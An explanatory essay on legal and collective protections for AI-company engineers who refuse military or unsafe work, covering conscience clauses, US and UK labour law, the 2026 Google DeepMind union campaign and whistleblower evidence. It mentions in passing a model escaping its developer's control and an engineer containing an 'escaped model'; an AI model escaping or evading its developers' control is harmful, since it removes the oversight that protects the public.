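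Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, but it has a similar limit. Under *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), which concerned a man's convictions about climate change, the belief must be genuine, serious, coherent, about a weighty aspect of human life and worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the present state of information. The belief that killing is always wrong would pass that last test, but the belief that a model is not reliable enough to select targets might fail it, although that is the judgement an engineer is best qualified to make. British law also imposes no general duty to accommodate beliefs. An employer can defend a rule that disadvantages a group of believers by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

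### Proposals for AI developers

The most direct proposal for AI comes from Whittney Barth, a legal scholar at Emory University. In *AI's Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace* (2025), she considers whether a model based on the health care statutes could fill the gaps in employment law. Her interest began with Blake Lemoine, the engineer whom Google suspended and then dismissed in 2022 after he said that its LaMDA language model was sentient. He attributed this view partly to his spiritual beliefs.

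Barth's proposal would cover only technology workers who develop AI systems, as she explained in an interview, Van Witsen (2026), *Q&A*. Staff could still refuse work on religious grounds, but they would no longer have to present a moral concern as a religious one. She starts with developers because they see the technology change in real time. She also thinks harm to third parties, a common criticism of the health care statutes, is less of a problem in technology. She is mostly right about this, since few people need an unreleased model as urgently as a patient may need the treatment a doctor refuses to give. Her argument is less convincing for safety work. Someone who shared Lemoine's view of LaMDA might refuse to run hostile tests on a model because she thought them cruel, and the public would be worse off if nobody else ran them.

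Wilson and Petersen (2024), in *Ordinary Conscience and Pretend Offenses*, also want protection broader than Title VII, but they focus on government staff and concede that such protection may be "a big ask of private employers". DeepMind staff who sought union recognition in May 2026 asked for a right of "moral refusal", according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

Professional codes mostly appeal to an engineer's sense of duty and do not protect her if she follows it, because an employer that has not signed them can dismiss her for obeying them. The software engineering code of two American computing societies tells members to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. The draft in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* asks signatories to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" and acknowledges that people vary widely in their power to speak out. The AI Craftspeople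 Guild's *Manifesto* includes the heading "The Right and Duty to Refuse".

Sharma (2025) would strengthen such duties by making AI engineering a regulated profession and shifting control over design from companies to engineers. In the Fordham University interview *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI*, she suggests that engineers could then refuse as a profession to build facial recognition for the police if they thought the science too inaccurate. This collective refusal would bind even engineers who disagreed with it, so it protects something other than individual conscience.

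### Leaving Google DeepMind

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is research scientist Alex Turner's account of spending the spring of 2026 trying to limit what Google would let the US military do with its models. In February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its models, and Turner expected Google to face the same demand. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal with contract terms Google could offer instead.

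The proposal would have allowed some military work, including missile defence, logistics and most research. It would have required human control over each use of force and forbidden the use of AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts, and any delay would have been limited to ten days.

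Turner took the idea to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, hoping he would lead the review body, but Dean did not take up that suggestion. On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the document. They passed him to members of their teams, who told him not to expect an answer for months. Google had signed by the end of April.

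The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters on request. Turner found he could no longer work and left without another job.

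Hassabis has defended the company's direction by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic governments need its help. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews. The same account reports that Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, who thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified military use, resigned in October. A Google director had already resigned over the contracts in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026).

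An ordinary conscience clause would probably not have kept Turner at Google. He objected to the terms on which Google supplied a general-purpose model, though nobody had asked him to work on a weapon. Almost any improvement to that model might reach the Pentagon. He wanted Google to change its policy, and exempting one employee would not do that.

Sofia Liguori's case shows the same limit more clearly. She was a DeepMind engineer working on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently, the sort of project a company might move an objector to. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had come to see her own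 project as "building the nice face of the devil".

A clause that lets staff refuse work on moral grounds suits someone who objects to a particular task. Liz O'Sullivan worked at Clarifai, a small AI company that was analysing aerial images for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance programme. Maldonado (2019) reports in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* that she asked the chief executive whether the technology would be used in weapons. He later told staff that it would probably be used in autonomous weapons, and she left the next day. She might have stayed if she could have done other work at Clarifai, though she had also asked for ethical commitments from the whole company.

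### Drafting a workable clause

A company or a legislature could start from something like this invented text:

> An employee may decline an assignment that she sincerely believes would involve her directly in serious wrong. She must tell the company in writing within ten working days of learning the assignment's purpose, and hand over her work safely. The company will offer her comparable work at the same pay and grade unless doing so would substantially burden its business. It will not count her refusal against her in decisions about pay, equity or promotion.

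Most disputes would concern the word "directly". Training a model to pick out vehicles in drone footage for a targeting system is direct involvement, but repairing the software that trains every model the company sells is not, even if one customer is an army. Improving a model's general ability to read maps is a hard case between the two. A fixed list of subjects, such as weapons and mass surveillance, would be more predictable, but it would leave out any the company had not foreseen.

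An employee can object only to work she knows about. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind researcher who said that many colleagues had not heard of the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it. The notice period should therefore start when the employee learns what the work is for, and the company should name the customer and intended use when it assigns the work. If secrecy rules prevent the company from naming them, she should be able to decline the assignment for that reason alone.

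A short signed statement should normally be enough to prove sincerity. BYU notes that American courts already judge sincerity by neutral factors, including whether the belief is fixed and sincerely held. A company could reasonably question an engineer who had volunteered for an identical project a month earlier. But it should allow for changes of mind, especially after new information. Liguori, for example, had worked at DeepMind for three years before she resigned. The company can discourage false claims more simply by choosing the replacement work itself, since someone who only wants to escape a dull project has little to gain if the next one could be duller. The military draft law used the same idea by requiring objectors to do other service.

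Reassignment is easy in a large company but may be impossible in a start-up with one product, which is why the draft borrows the *Groff* test. If the company has no other work to offer, a fair clause would let the employee leave with severance pay and her vested shares, without having to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

An objector's salary is much easier to protect than her promotion. If the military project is the company's most important work that year and the engineers who stay on it achieve something impressive, a manager who promotes them is rewarding results, but the objector still falls behind. The clause can forbid the manager to mark her down for refusing, and it can make the company prove a legitimate reason if her rating drops soon afterwards, but it can't give her credit for work she didn't do.

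The right also has to yield in an emergency. An engineer who is containing an escaped model should not be able to walk out because she learns who the customer is and objects. She should keep doing whatever is necessary to prevent serious harm until someone competent takes over, for perhaps 48 hours at most. The clause should define an emergency as a danger to people or to important systems, because otherwise managers may treat product launches as emergencies.

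### Two refusals and twelve

How much a refusal affects a project depends on how quickly the company can replace people. Suppose 20 equally productive engineers have to adapt a model for a military customer, a job that takes the full team six months (120 engineer-months). Some of them refuse on the first day. Finding and training replacements takes two months, after which two new engineers can start at the beginning of each month until the team is back to 20.

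| Engineers who refuse | Engineer-months lost while the company fills the gap | Project length with replacements | Project length without replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 12 | 54 | 8.7 months | 15 months |

Two refusals delay the project by about six days, which a manager might not notice. Twelve delay it by almost three months. Six times as many refusals cause more than thirteen times the delay because the last replacements arrive so late. If the customer needs the system within eight months, the company can still deliver on time after two refusals but not after twelve.

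The assumption of equal productivity matters a great deal, because if two refusers are the only people who know how to test the system for a dangerous fault, the company must wait for their replacements or go ahead without the test. Turner reasoned similarly when he concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might change course for a few people it could hardly replace. Dean did leave in August 2026, although no public information connects his departure to the contract.

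### Whether refusal is worth protecting

People are responsible for what they do, even when somebody else would do it in their place, so the moral argument for a clause does not depend on refusals causing any delay. A soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner is right to refuse, even if the next man in line will fire. Opponents can answer that an engineer, unlike a conscript, is free to resign. Resigning is easier for a researcher whom rival companies would hire immediately, but much harder for one whose visa depends on her job or whose shares have not vested.

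Refusals can also give managers early warning of trouble. If 12 of 20 engineers decline a project, their manager learns, before the company has signed the contract or built the system, of objections that might never have come up in a staff meeting. However, the warning stays inside the company, and the manager may simply replace the engineers. A company could make the warning more useful by sending its board a quarterly count of refusals for each project, with the reasons but no names.

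A refusal clause would keep people who object to a particular task but do little to keep those who have lost faith in the company, so the case that it would improve retention is weaker than it looks. Turner thought he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed, and reassignment would not have satisfied Liguori.

Critics of refusal point out that employers can easily find colleagues willing to do the work. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 74% of engineers said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". Survey answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, but the figure suggests that employers would soon replace an objector. In 2018, after thousands of Google staff signed a petition and several resigned, the company decided not to renew its work on Project Maven.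 Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and automation had since reduced that kind of leverage. No wording of a right to refuse can fix this problem. The objection defeats the claim that individual refusals will stop bad projects, but it does not affect the argument from integrity.

A more troubling possibility is that the most careful people will leave the riskiest projects. If the four engineers who worry most about a targeting system all move to weather forecasting, the remaining sixteen may build it with fewer checks. Hassabis has long argued for staying involved to influence decisions. Turner replies that this influence produced no binding limit in the Pentagon contract. But his own essay offers some evidence for Hassabis's view, citing a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. To reduce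 the risk, the clause could let an engineer decline to build a system but continue reviewing its safety. It could also forbid the company to proceed until it had filled any safety post that a refusal left vacant.

Critics also fear that employees would abuse the clause and overwhelm employers with claims. BYU calls this largely speculative because courts routinely test whether objections are sincere. An AI company would probably face more political objections than religious ones, and political objections change faster and are harder to test. But the company's control over reassignment should deter most opportunists.

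The hardest objection to this right is that it might give staff a veto over lawful customers. In a democracy, elected governments decide what their armed forces need, and engineers at a private company have no special authority to overrule them. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests. A company that loses a government's trust can also lose much more than one contract. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products.

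A conscience clause lets each engineer abstain and leaves the company free to serve the customer with other people. This works when two engineers refuse. When twelve do, abstaining has much the same effect as blocking the work, and the company could invoke the limit on substantial burdens. It might release six of them and order the other six to stay, though their objections are identical. It could choose by date of request, seniority or lot, but each method would force some people to do work the clause was meant to spare them. An individual right of refusal therefore becomes less dependable as more people share the objection, and the six who had to stay would need some way to bargain as a group.

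## Unions, joint letters and strikes

Engineers who share an objection can write a joint letter, form a union or stop work together. The best-known success came at Google in 2018, without a union or a lawsuit. After about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

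No law or contract bound Google to those principles. Google removed the pledge in February 2025 and signed its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026. The Next Web reports that Google had also dismissed the leaders of the ethics team it created after the protest. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher says that staff leverage was never "very direct" and worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue. If so, staff could rely on the pledge only while Google expected to lose by breaking it.

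### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, in which employees act together, or on behalf of others, over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *Timekeeping Systems* (1997), a software engineer emailed his colleagues a sarcastic analysis of a new holiday policy, disputing management's claim that it would give them more time off. The company dismissed him. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held that he had been trying to rally his colleagues against the policy and ordered the company to take him back.

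An employee who thinks her company punished her for such activity has six months to file a charge with the Board. She can't sue on her own, so if the Board's general counsel declines to take up her case, she normally has no further recourse under this law. If she wins, she usually gets back her job and her lost pay, whereas the Senate's whistleblower bill would double the lost pay.

The act excludes independent contractors, supervisors and managers. Anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, assign or responsibly direct other employees can count as a supervisor, and one of these powers is enough. A research lead who decides which of four colleagues runs each experiment, and answers for their results, may be a supervisor even if she has never hired anyone. Managers make and carry out company policy at their own discretion, so a safety specialist who sets the conditions for releasing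 a model could count as one. The act might therefore protect an ordinary engineer who signs a letter about a dangerous launch, but not the research lead and safety specialist who know most about it.

### Protests about what a product does

Employees may also appeal to lawmakers or the public, provided the subject affects them as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a union newsletter that criticised the president for vetoing a minimum wage increase, but it warned that the link to employees' interests can become too remote. The link is often too remote when employees protest about a product's effect on other people. In 2004 the Board refused to protect nursing home staff who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because their complaint concerned the residents rather than their own working conditions.

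Attacking the employer's product is even riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against an employee of the circuit-board maker Endicott Interconnect Technologies who had written online after a round of layoffs that its managers were ruining the business. In 2016, however, a federal appeals court protected satellite-television installers because the deception they had exposed was closely connected to their pay. They had told a reporter that their employer docked their pay if they failed to connect receivers to phone lines, and encouraged them to mislead customers about why the connection was necessary.

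A letter that only asks Google to stop selling to the Pentagon looks most like the technicians' leaflets, while one that asks for the right to decline weapons work without losing pay is closer to the installers' complaint. Staff can improve their chances by explaining in the letter how the issue affects their own work, although a court might find the link artificial if nobody had asked the signatories to build weapons.

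In 2020 Amazon dismissed two designers who had criticised its climate record and publicised warehouse workers' complaints about safety during the pandemic. The Board's officials judged the dismissals unlawful, but Amazon settled in 2021 and agreed to pay the designers' lost wages, so the case set no precedent on how far the act protects technology staff who campaign on wider issues.

SpaceX dismissed eight employees over a 2022 letter that criticised Elon Musk's public behaviour, and the National Labor Relations Board brought a case against the company. In 2025 a federal appeals court kept such proceedings on hold because it thought the Board's structure was probably unconstitutional. The Board dropped the case in early 2026, saying that SpaceX falls under a separate labour law for railways and airlines. That leaves some doubt about which law covers engineers at xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

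American staff who strike over working conditions keep the protection of the National Labor Relations Act, though the company may permanently replace them. Staff who stay at work and draw their salaries but refuse some of their tasks lose that protection. Engineers who jointly refused a military project but kept doing their other work could therefore be in a weaker legal position than engineers who walked out over their working conditions.

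### The letters of 2026

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI used two letters to try to stop the Pentagon from playing AI companies off against one another. In one, more than 100 Google staff who worked on AI asked Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, for limits like those Anthropic was defending. In the other, an open letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

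The companies did not take a common position. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, and by early May, according to Nolan, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had made deals similar to Google's. Anthropic, the only leading developer to refuse, was in court challenging its label as a supply chain risk.

Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees urged the company in April not to sign. Google signed anyway. The 2018 petition had more than six times as many signatures when Google was roughly half the size, so managers had less reason to expect trouble this time.

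In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which models do more and more of the research that produces their successors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

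It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The executives had their own reasons to worry, and each company loses less under a rule that binds them all than by giving up a contract alone, which may explain why this letter had a warmer reception than the ones about the Pentagon. The letter might also have better legal protection in the United States, because automated research threatens the signatories' own jobs. But a court would want the letter to make that connection, and a general warning about dangers to humanity might be too remote from their jobs.

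### The campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind staff in London began organising well before the Pentagon deal. In April 2025 Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind UK Team Reportedly Seeks to Unionize* relayed a report that about 300 of them wanted to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). They objected to the removal of the weapons pledge and to Google's work with the Israeli military, and at least five people had quit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an application covering Google UK from the CWU and a larger union, Unite, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

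The Pentagon contract revived the campaign. In an April 2026 vote among CWU members at DeepMind, 98% supported seeking union recognition. Recognition means that an employer accepts a union, voluntarily or under an order, as the body that bargains for a defined group of staff. Some reports described this as a vote by DeepMind's workers to unionise. Google replied that there had been no such vote, and Nolan confirms that the staff as a whole had not voted. The number of members who took part is not public, so the 98% is weak evidence of what their colleagues wanted.

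On 5 May the CWU and Unite asked Google to recognise them jointly. The staff behind the request wanted Google to:

- end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- restore its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms;
- create an independent ethics oversight body;
- let individuals refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

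Google had ten working days to answer. On 20 May it declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service. This opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

The first meeting, on 1 July, went badly. *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) reports that DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior leaders. An employee read out a letter alleging that Google had shut down or altered internal chat forums and stopped staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. Several people with knowledge of the meeting said human resources staff interrupted the reading twice. John Chadfield of the CWU called the talks "a time-wasting exercise". DeepMind denied that they had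 stalled, saying that the parties had agreed on next steps and had to begin by defining whom the unions wanted to represent. That is a normal place to begin, but it gave employees who wanted to discuss weapons little chance to do so.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report of the application. Google responded that it had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't, and had acted in good faith throughout.

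As of 1 December, organisers expected a ballot soon, but no date was public. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who had taken part in the campaign, published her contract's lifelong non-disparagement clause when she resigned. Staff describe DeepMind's management as "timid" about opposing them since then, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses in existing contracts. If it does, the campaign and its publicity will have won staff a concession before any union is recognised.

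The reports differ on how many people the unions would represent. WIRED gives about 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and describes that as the size of the London office. The unions have most likely applied to represent a group somewhat smaller than the whole office. Both figures are below DeepMind's total British workforce, which was reportedly about 2,000 in 2025.

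### How a union wins recognition in Britain

A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses and has at least 21 workers, the union can ask the CAC to order recognition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this easier from 6 April 2026, a month before the DeepMind request.

At least 10% of the bargaining unit, the group of staff the unions want to represent, must belong to the unions. Burges Salmon confirms that the threshold is still 10%, though ministers can now cut it to as little as 2%. Unions no longer have to show that most of the group would probably support them, which used to mean collecting a petition or similar evidence.

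The CAC then settles the bargaining unit if the two sides can't agree. Wikimedia's British staff went through this in autumn 2026. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) says the CAC set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. The choice of unit can decide whether a campaign succeeds. If the CAC put all 7,000 of Google's British staff into one unit, the unions would need about 700 members instead of 100, many of them in offices where few people have thought about military AI.

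If most workers in the unit already belong to the unions, the CAC can normally order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise, everyone in the unit can vote, including non-members. Before April, the unions needed a majority of the votes and support from at least 40% of the unit. *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (Rowlands, Bracebridge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple majority of votes cast is now enough.

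| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to apply, at 10% | 100 | 120 |
| Members needed if ministers cut the threshold to 2% | 20 | 24 |
| Fewest votes that could have won under the 40% rule | 400 | 480 |
| Votes needed now if half the unit takes part | 251 | 301 |

Organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half of the 1,200 will vote. At that turnout, they could win with the support of about a quarter of the office, which would not have been enough under the old rule. Such a win would be legally valid but a weak basis for a strike. If they lose, the unions will normally have to wait three years before they can apply again for the same staff.

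Unions have also gained a right, from 30 October 2026, to enter workplaces to recruit, but not to organise strikes. An employer that repeatedly breaks an access agreement can face fines of up to £500,000. Google soon agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. These aims might appeal to staff who don't object to military customers.

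### Whether Google would have to bargain over ethics

Union recognition would not by itself oblige the employer to negotiate over the Pentagon contract. When the CAC orders an employer to recognise a union, the law requires negotiations only about "pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. In their petition at Google UK, the unions ask to bargain only on those three subjects. DeepMind's lawyers rely on this limit, according to Steinhorn, and they appear to be right about which subjects are compulsory.

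The courts read the law's wording fairly generously. The airline Jet2 refused to negotiate with its pilots' union about most of its rostering arrangements, arguing that the law covered only proposals that would give individual pilots contractual rights. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected that argument and allowed the union's appeal. But rosters determine when pilots work, and an independent ethics body has no comparable connection with anyone's hours or pay.

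A right to refuse projects is harder to classify. The union could argue that a promise not to cut an objector's salary or bonus relates to pay. The rest of the clause concerns which work she does, and another part of British labour law treats the allocation of work as separate from pay and hours. Google would probably have to discuss the promise about pay but not the right to refuse.

It is unclear whether share schemes count as pay. The pilots had also asked for one, and Jet2 denied that it was pay, but the Court of Appeal did not have to decide the point. If share schemes are not pay, engineers who receive much of their income in shares would have that income left outside compulsory bargaining.

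Even on a compulsory subject, Google would have to negotiate but not agree. A British collective agreement is presumed not to be legally binding unless it says in writing that it is. Some of its terms can still become part of each employee's contract, which the employee can then enforce. A right to decline weapons work would be well suited to inclusion in those contracts, but a general promise not to sell AI for weapons probably wouldn't be, and staff could be left with another pledge that Google could withdraw.

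### Whether staff could strike over customers

The CWU's campaign may include "research strikes", in which DeepMind staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Workers who strike usually break their contracts, and a union that calls the strike is liable for persuading them to do so. British law protects the union only if it acts in a trade dispute. According to Ludlow's *Industrial Action*, this must be a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline.

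In a similar dispute in 1977, BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of a football cup final to South Africa because they opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal stopped them, since they were trying to control what the BBC broadcast. But Lord Denning suggested that there might have been a trade dispute if the technicians had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

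DeepMind staff's best argument is that they have asked for something very like that term. The House of Lords later weakened this argument by warning that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute simply by demanding a new clause. In 2003, though, the same court accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil were in a trade dispute, because they disagreed with the school about what their jobs required. An engineer whom DeepMind told to adapt Gemini for a targeting system could make a similar case, though it would be much harder for one working on Gemini's grammar.

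The union's other demands could also defeat the claim. In 1983 a union of telephone engineers said that it was fighting to protect jobs when it took action against Mercury, a private competitor to the state network. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the Court of Appeal examined the union's letters and documents and concluded that it probably couldn't show that this was its motive, rather than political opposition to government policy. In a 1998 case that Old Square Chambers summarises, a judge halted a series of strikes partly because they had "a wholly political flavour". Google's lawyers could cite the CWU's public statement that the staff wanted to end the use of Google AI by Israel and the US military.

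A strike mainly to make Google drop those customers would therefore probably be unlawful. A strike mainly for a right to refuse military work has a reasonable chance of being lawful if the union first negotiates for that right, ballots its members on it and gives Google proper notice. Members have been able to vote electronically since 31 August 2026. The law protects employees from dismissal for taking part in a lawful strike. If the strike were unlawful, Google could ask a court to stop the union, and employees who took part would risk their jobs. If they came to work but refused to work on Gemini, Google might also refuse to pay them for the work they did.

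### How much power AI staff have

Acting together makes retaliation harder. A manager can plausibly find fault with one engineer, but dismissing forty who signed the same letter would disrupt the company's work and look like punishment. A union can also speak for employees who want to stay anonymous, through officials the company can't dismiss. Chadfield could publicly accuse DeepMind of bad faith while the employees who briefed reporters went unnamed.

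These workers are also hard to replace. Staff told Steinhorn that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years because it is so worried about losing researchers. Liguori argued that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, though she added that a strike was not close. She may be overestimating the effect of a strike by researchers alone. The Pentagon could keep using the models it already had, and Google could move some work to its other offices. A strike would hurt Google most by delaying its next model while its competitors carried on.

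Most technology workers have little experience of organising. Steinhorn cites official American figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% of other workers. Google employees in the United States formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. It has negotiated agreements for Google's contractors, according to Khalili, but Alphabet does not recognise it for collective bargaining.

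The objection that staff might gain a veto over lawful customers is stronger against a union than against a conscience clause, because a union could withdraw a whole department's labour at once. The DeepMind organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them in Britain. If staff at every leading developer won a veto over military customers, an elected government might be unable to get a comparable model elsewhere.

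The DeepMind campaign could not achieve anything close to that outcome soon, and the objection applies to some of its demands more than others. Ending all use by the US military would override a government's choice of supplier. An ethics body that advised on contracts, or a right for individuals to do other work, would leave that choice largely intact. The objection hardly applies to "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked elected officials to act. Company executives aren't elected either, though they answer to shareholders and regulators for the contracts they sign.

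Disagreement among staff may be a bigger obstacle than the law. A recognised union bargains for everyone in its unit, including colleagues who like the Pentagon contract or joined only for help with pay. Technology workers don't always follow organisers. Workers at the game developer Rockstar voted down a union recognition deal days after the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI in November 2026 (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI staff in the United States worry more about the risk to human survival than about military contracts. A union that campaigned on both could struggle to agree on which to strike over.

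Automation could weaken all of these groups. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so a company may need fewer people to keep operating during a strike. In the short term, this could strengthen the people who remain. If models run most experiments but ten engineers still have to check the results before training can continue, those ten can delay training by striking. They would lose that power once the company trusted a model to do the checking.

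DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that this is a reason to unionise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable. They have a point, since a right that staff win while they are scarce can last after they stop being scarce if it becomes part of their contracts. But such a right would not protect them from redundancy, and a company that needed only a few researchers could hire people who had no objections.

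## Whether protection leads to useful disclosure

An engineer's warning may fail to prevent harm even if she has a strong legal claim against retaliation, a contract that lets her speak and a hotline that works. She first has to notice a danger, judge it serious, know a safe way to report it and actually do so. Someone with the power to act then has to believe her and use that power.

If each of these six steps has a 70% chance of success once the one before it has succeeded, the chance that all six succeed is about 12%. A perfect law against retaliation, which made her certain to report, would raise that only to 17%. The 70% is invented, and the true figures surely differ from step to step. But a law that fixes one step can't make up for failures at the others.

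| Step | What helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She notices the danger | Little in the law; a duty to tell staff what their work is for | Her team sees only part of the system |
| She judges it serious | Freedom to consult a lawyer or an external evaluator | The test results are ambiguous |
| She knows a safe channel | Notices to staff, published policies, simple statutes | She can't tell whether the law covers her |
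| She reports | Bans on retaliation and silencing terms, protection for equity | She fears for her visa or her career |
| Someone believes her | Joint letters, evaluators who can check her evidence | The official lacks the expertise |
| Someone acts | Reports to the board, union bargaining, safety rules with penalties | The launch date comes first |

Most whistleblower law concentrates on the decision to report. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests had already made that decision. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) draws on their emails to top executives. The warning failed because the executives put the release schedule first. A stronger ban on retaliation would have helped only if fear had kept the two employees from going to a regulator, and nobody has reported that it did.

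### What studies of fraud and retaliation found

Nobody has counted how often warnings from AI staff prevent harm, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Groups such as journalists, other regulators and investors exposed most of the rest.

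In a study of famous frauds, 82% of the cases with a named whistleblowing employee involved that person reporting that they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. The figure may overstate the usual risk, because the study would not include people whose complaints a company settled quietly. It would also leave out people who kept silent.

Reports inside a company seem to be useful too. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million reports from a firm that runs hotlines for American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them over the following three years. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that more hotline reports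 mean more misconduct.

Employees who claim retaliation seldom win. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the Labor Department's first stage and 6.5% of appeals to its judges. Many lost on a legal point, such as a missed deadline or an employer the act did not cover, before anyone considered why the company had dismissed them. The department's later totals across all its whistleblower statutes are similar. It upholds only a few percent of complaints, though very roughly a fifth end in a settlement.

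The figures don't show how many of those complaints were weak, but they are relevant because the federal AI bills would send whistleblowers to the same department first. A lawyer would give these numbers to an engineer who asked about her chances.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed its financial whistleblower laws after disasters, Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron collapsed and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 crisis. They want Congress to act sooner on AI. This history also makes the evidence from finance an imperfect guide to AI, because that evidence mostly concerns things that had already happened.

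A bookkeeper who finds two sets of accounts can copy both, and an investigator can compare them with the bank's records. A tester who thinks next year's model will escape its developer's control has, at most, some worrying results from this year's. If officials act on her warning and nothing goes wrong, they can't easily tell whether they prevented a disaster or she was mistaken. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should count modelling, simulation and reasoned prediction as evidence, rather than wait for observed harm. Doing so should make officials more willing to listen to the tester, but it wouldn't give them a law to enforce.

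Many warnings about AI concern a present fact, such as a test nobody is watching, a promised check that a manager skipped, or a published statement that contradicts an internal log. The research on fraud applies fairly well to these cases because someone can verify them. It applies much less to an engineer whose whole complaint is that the industry is moving too fast.

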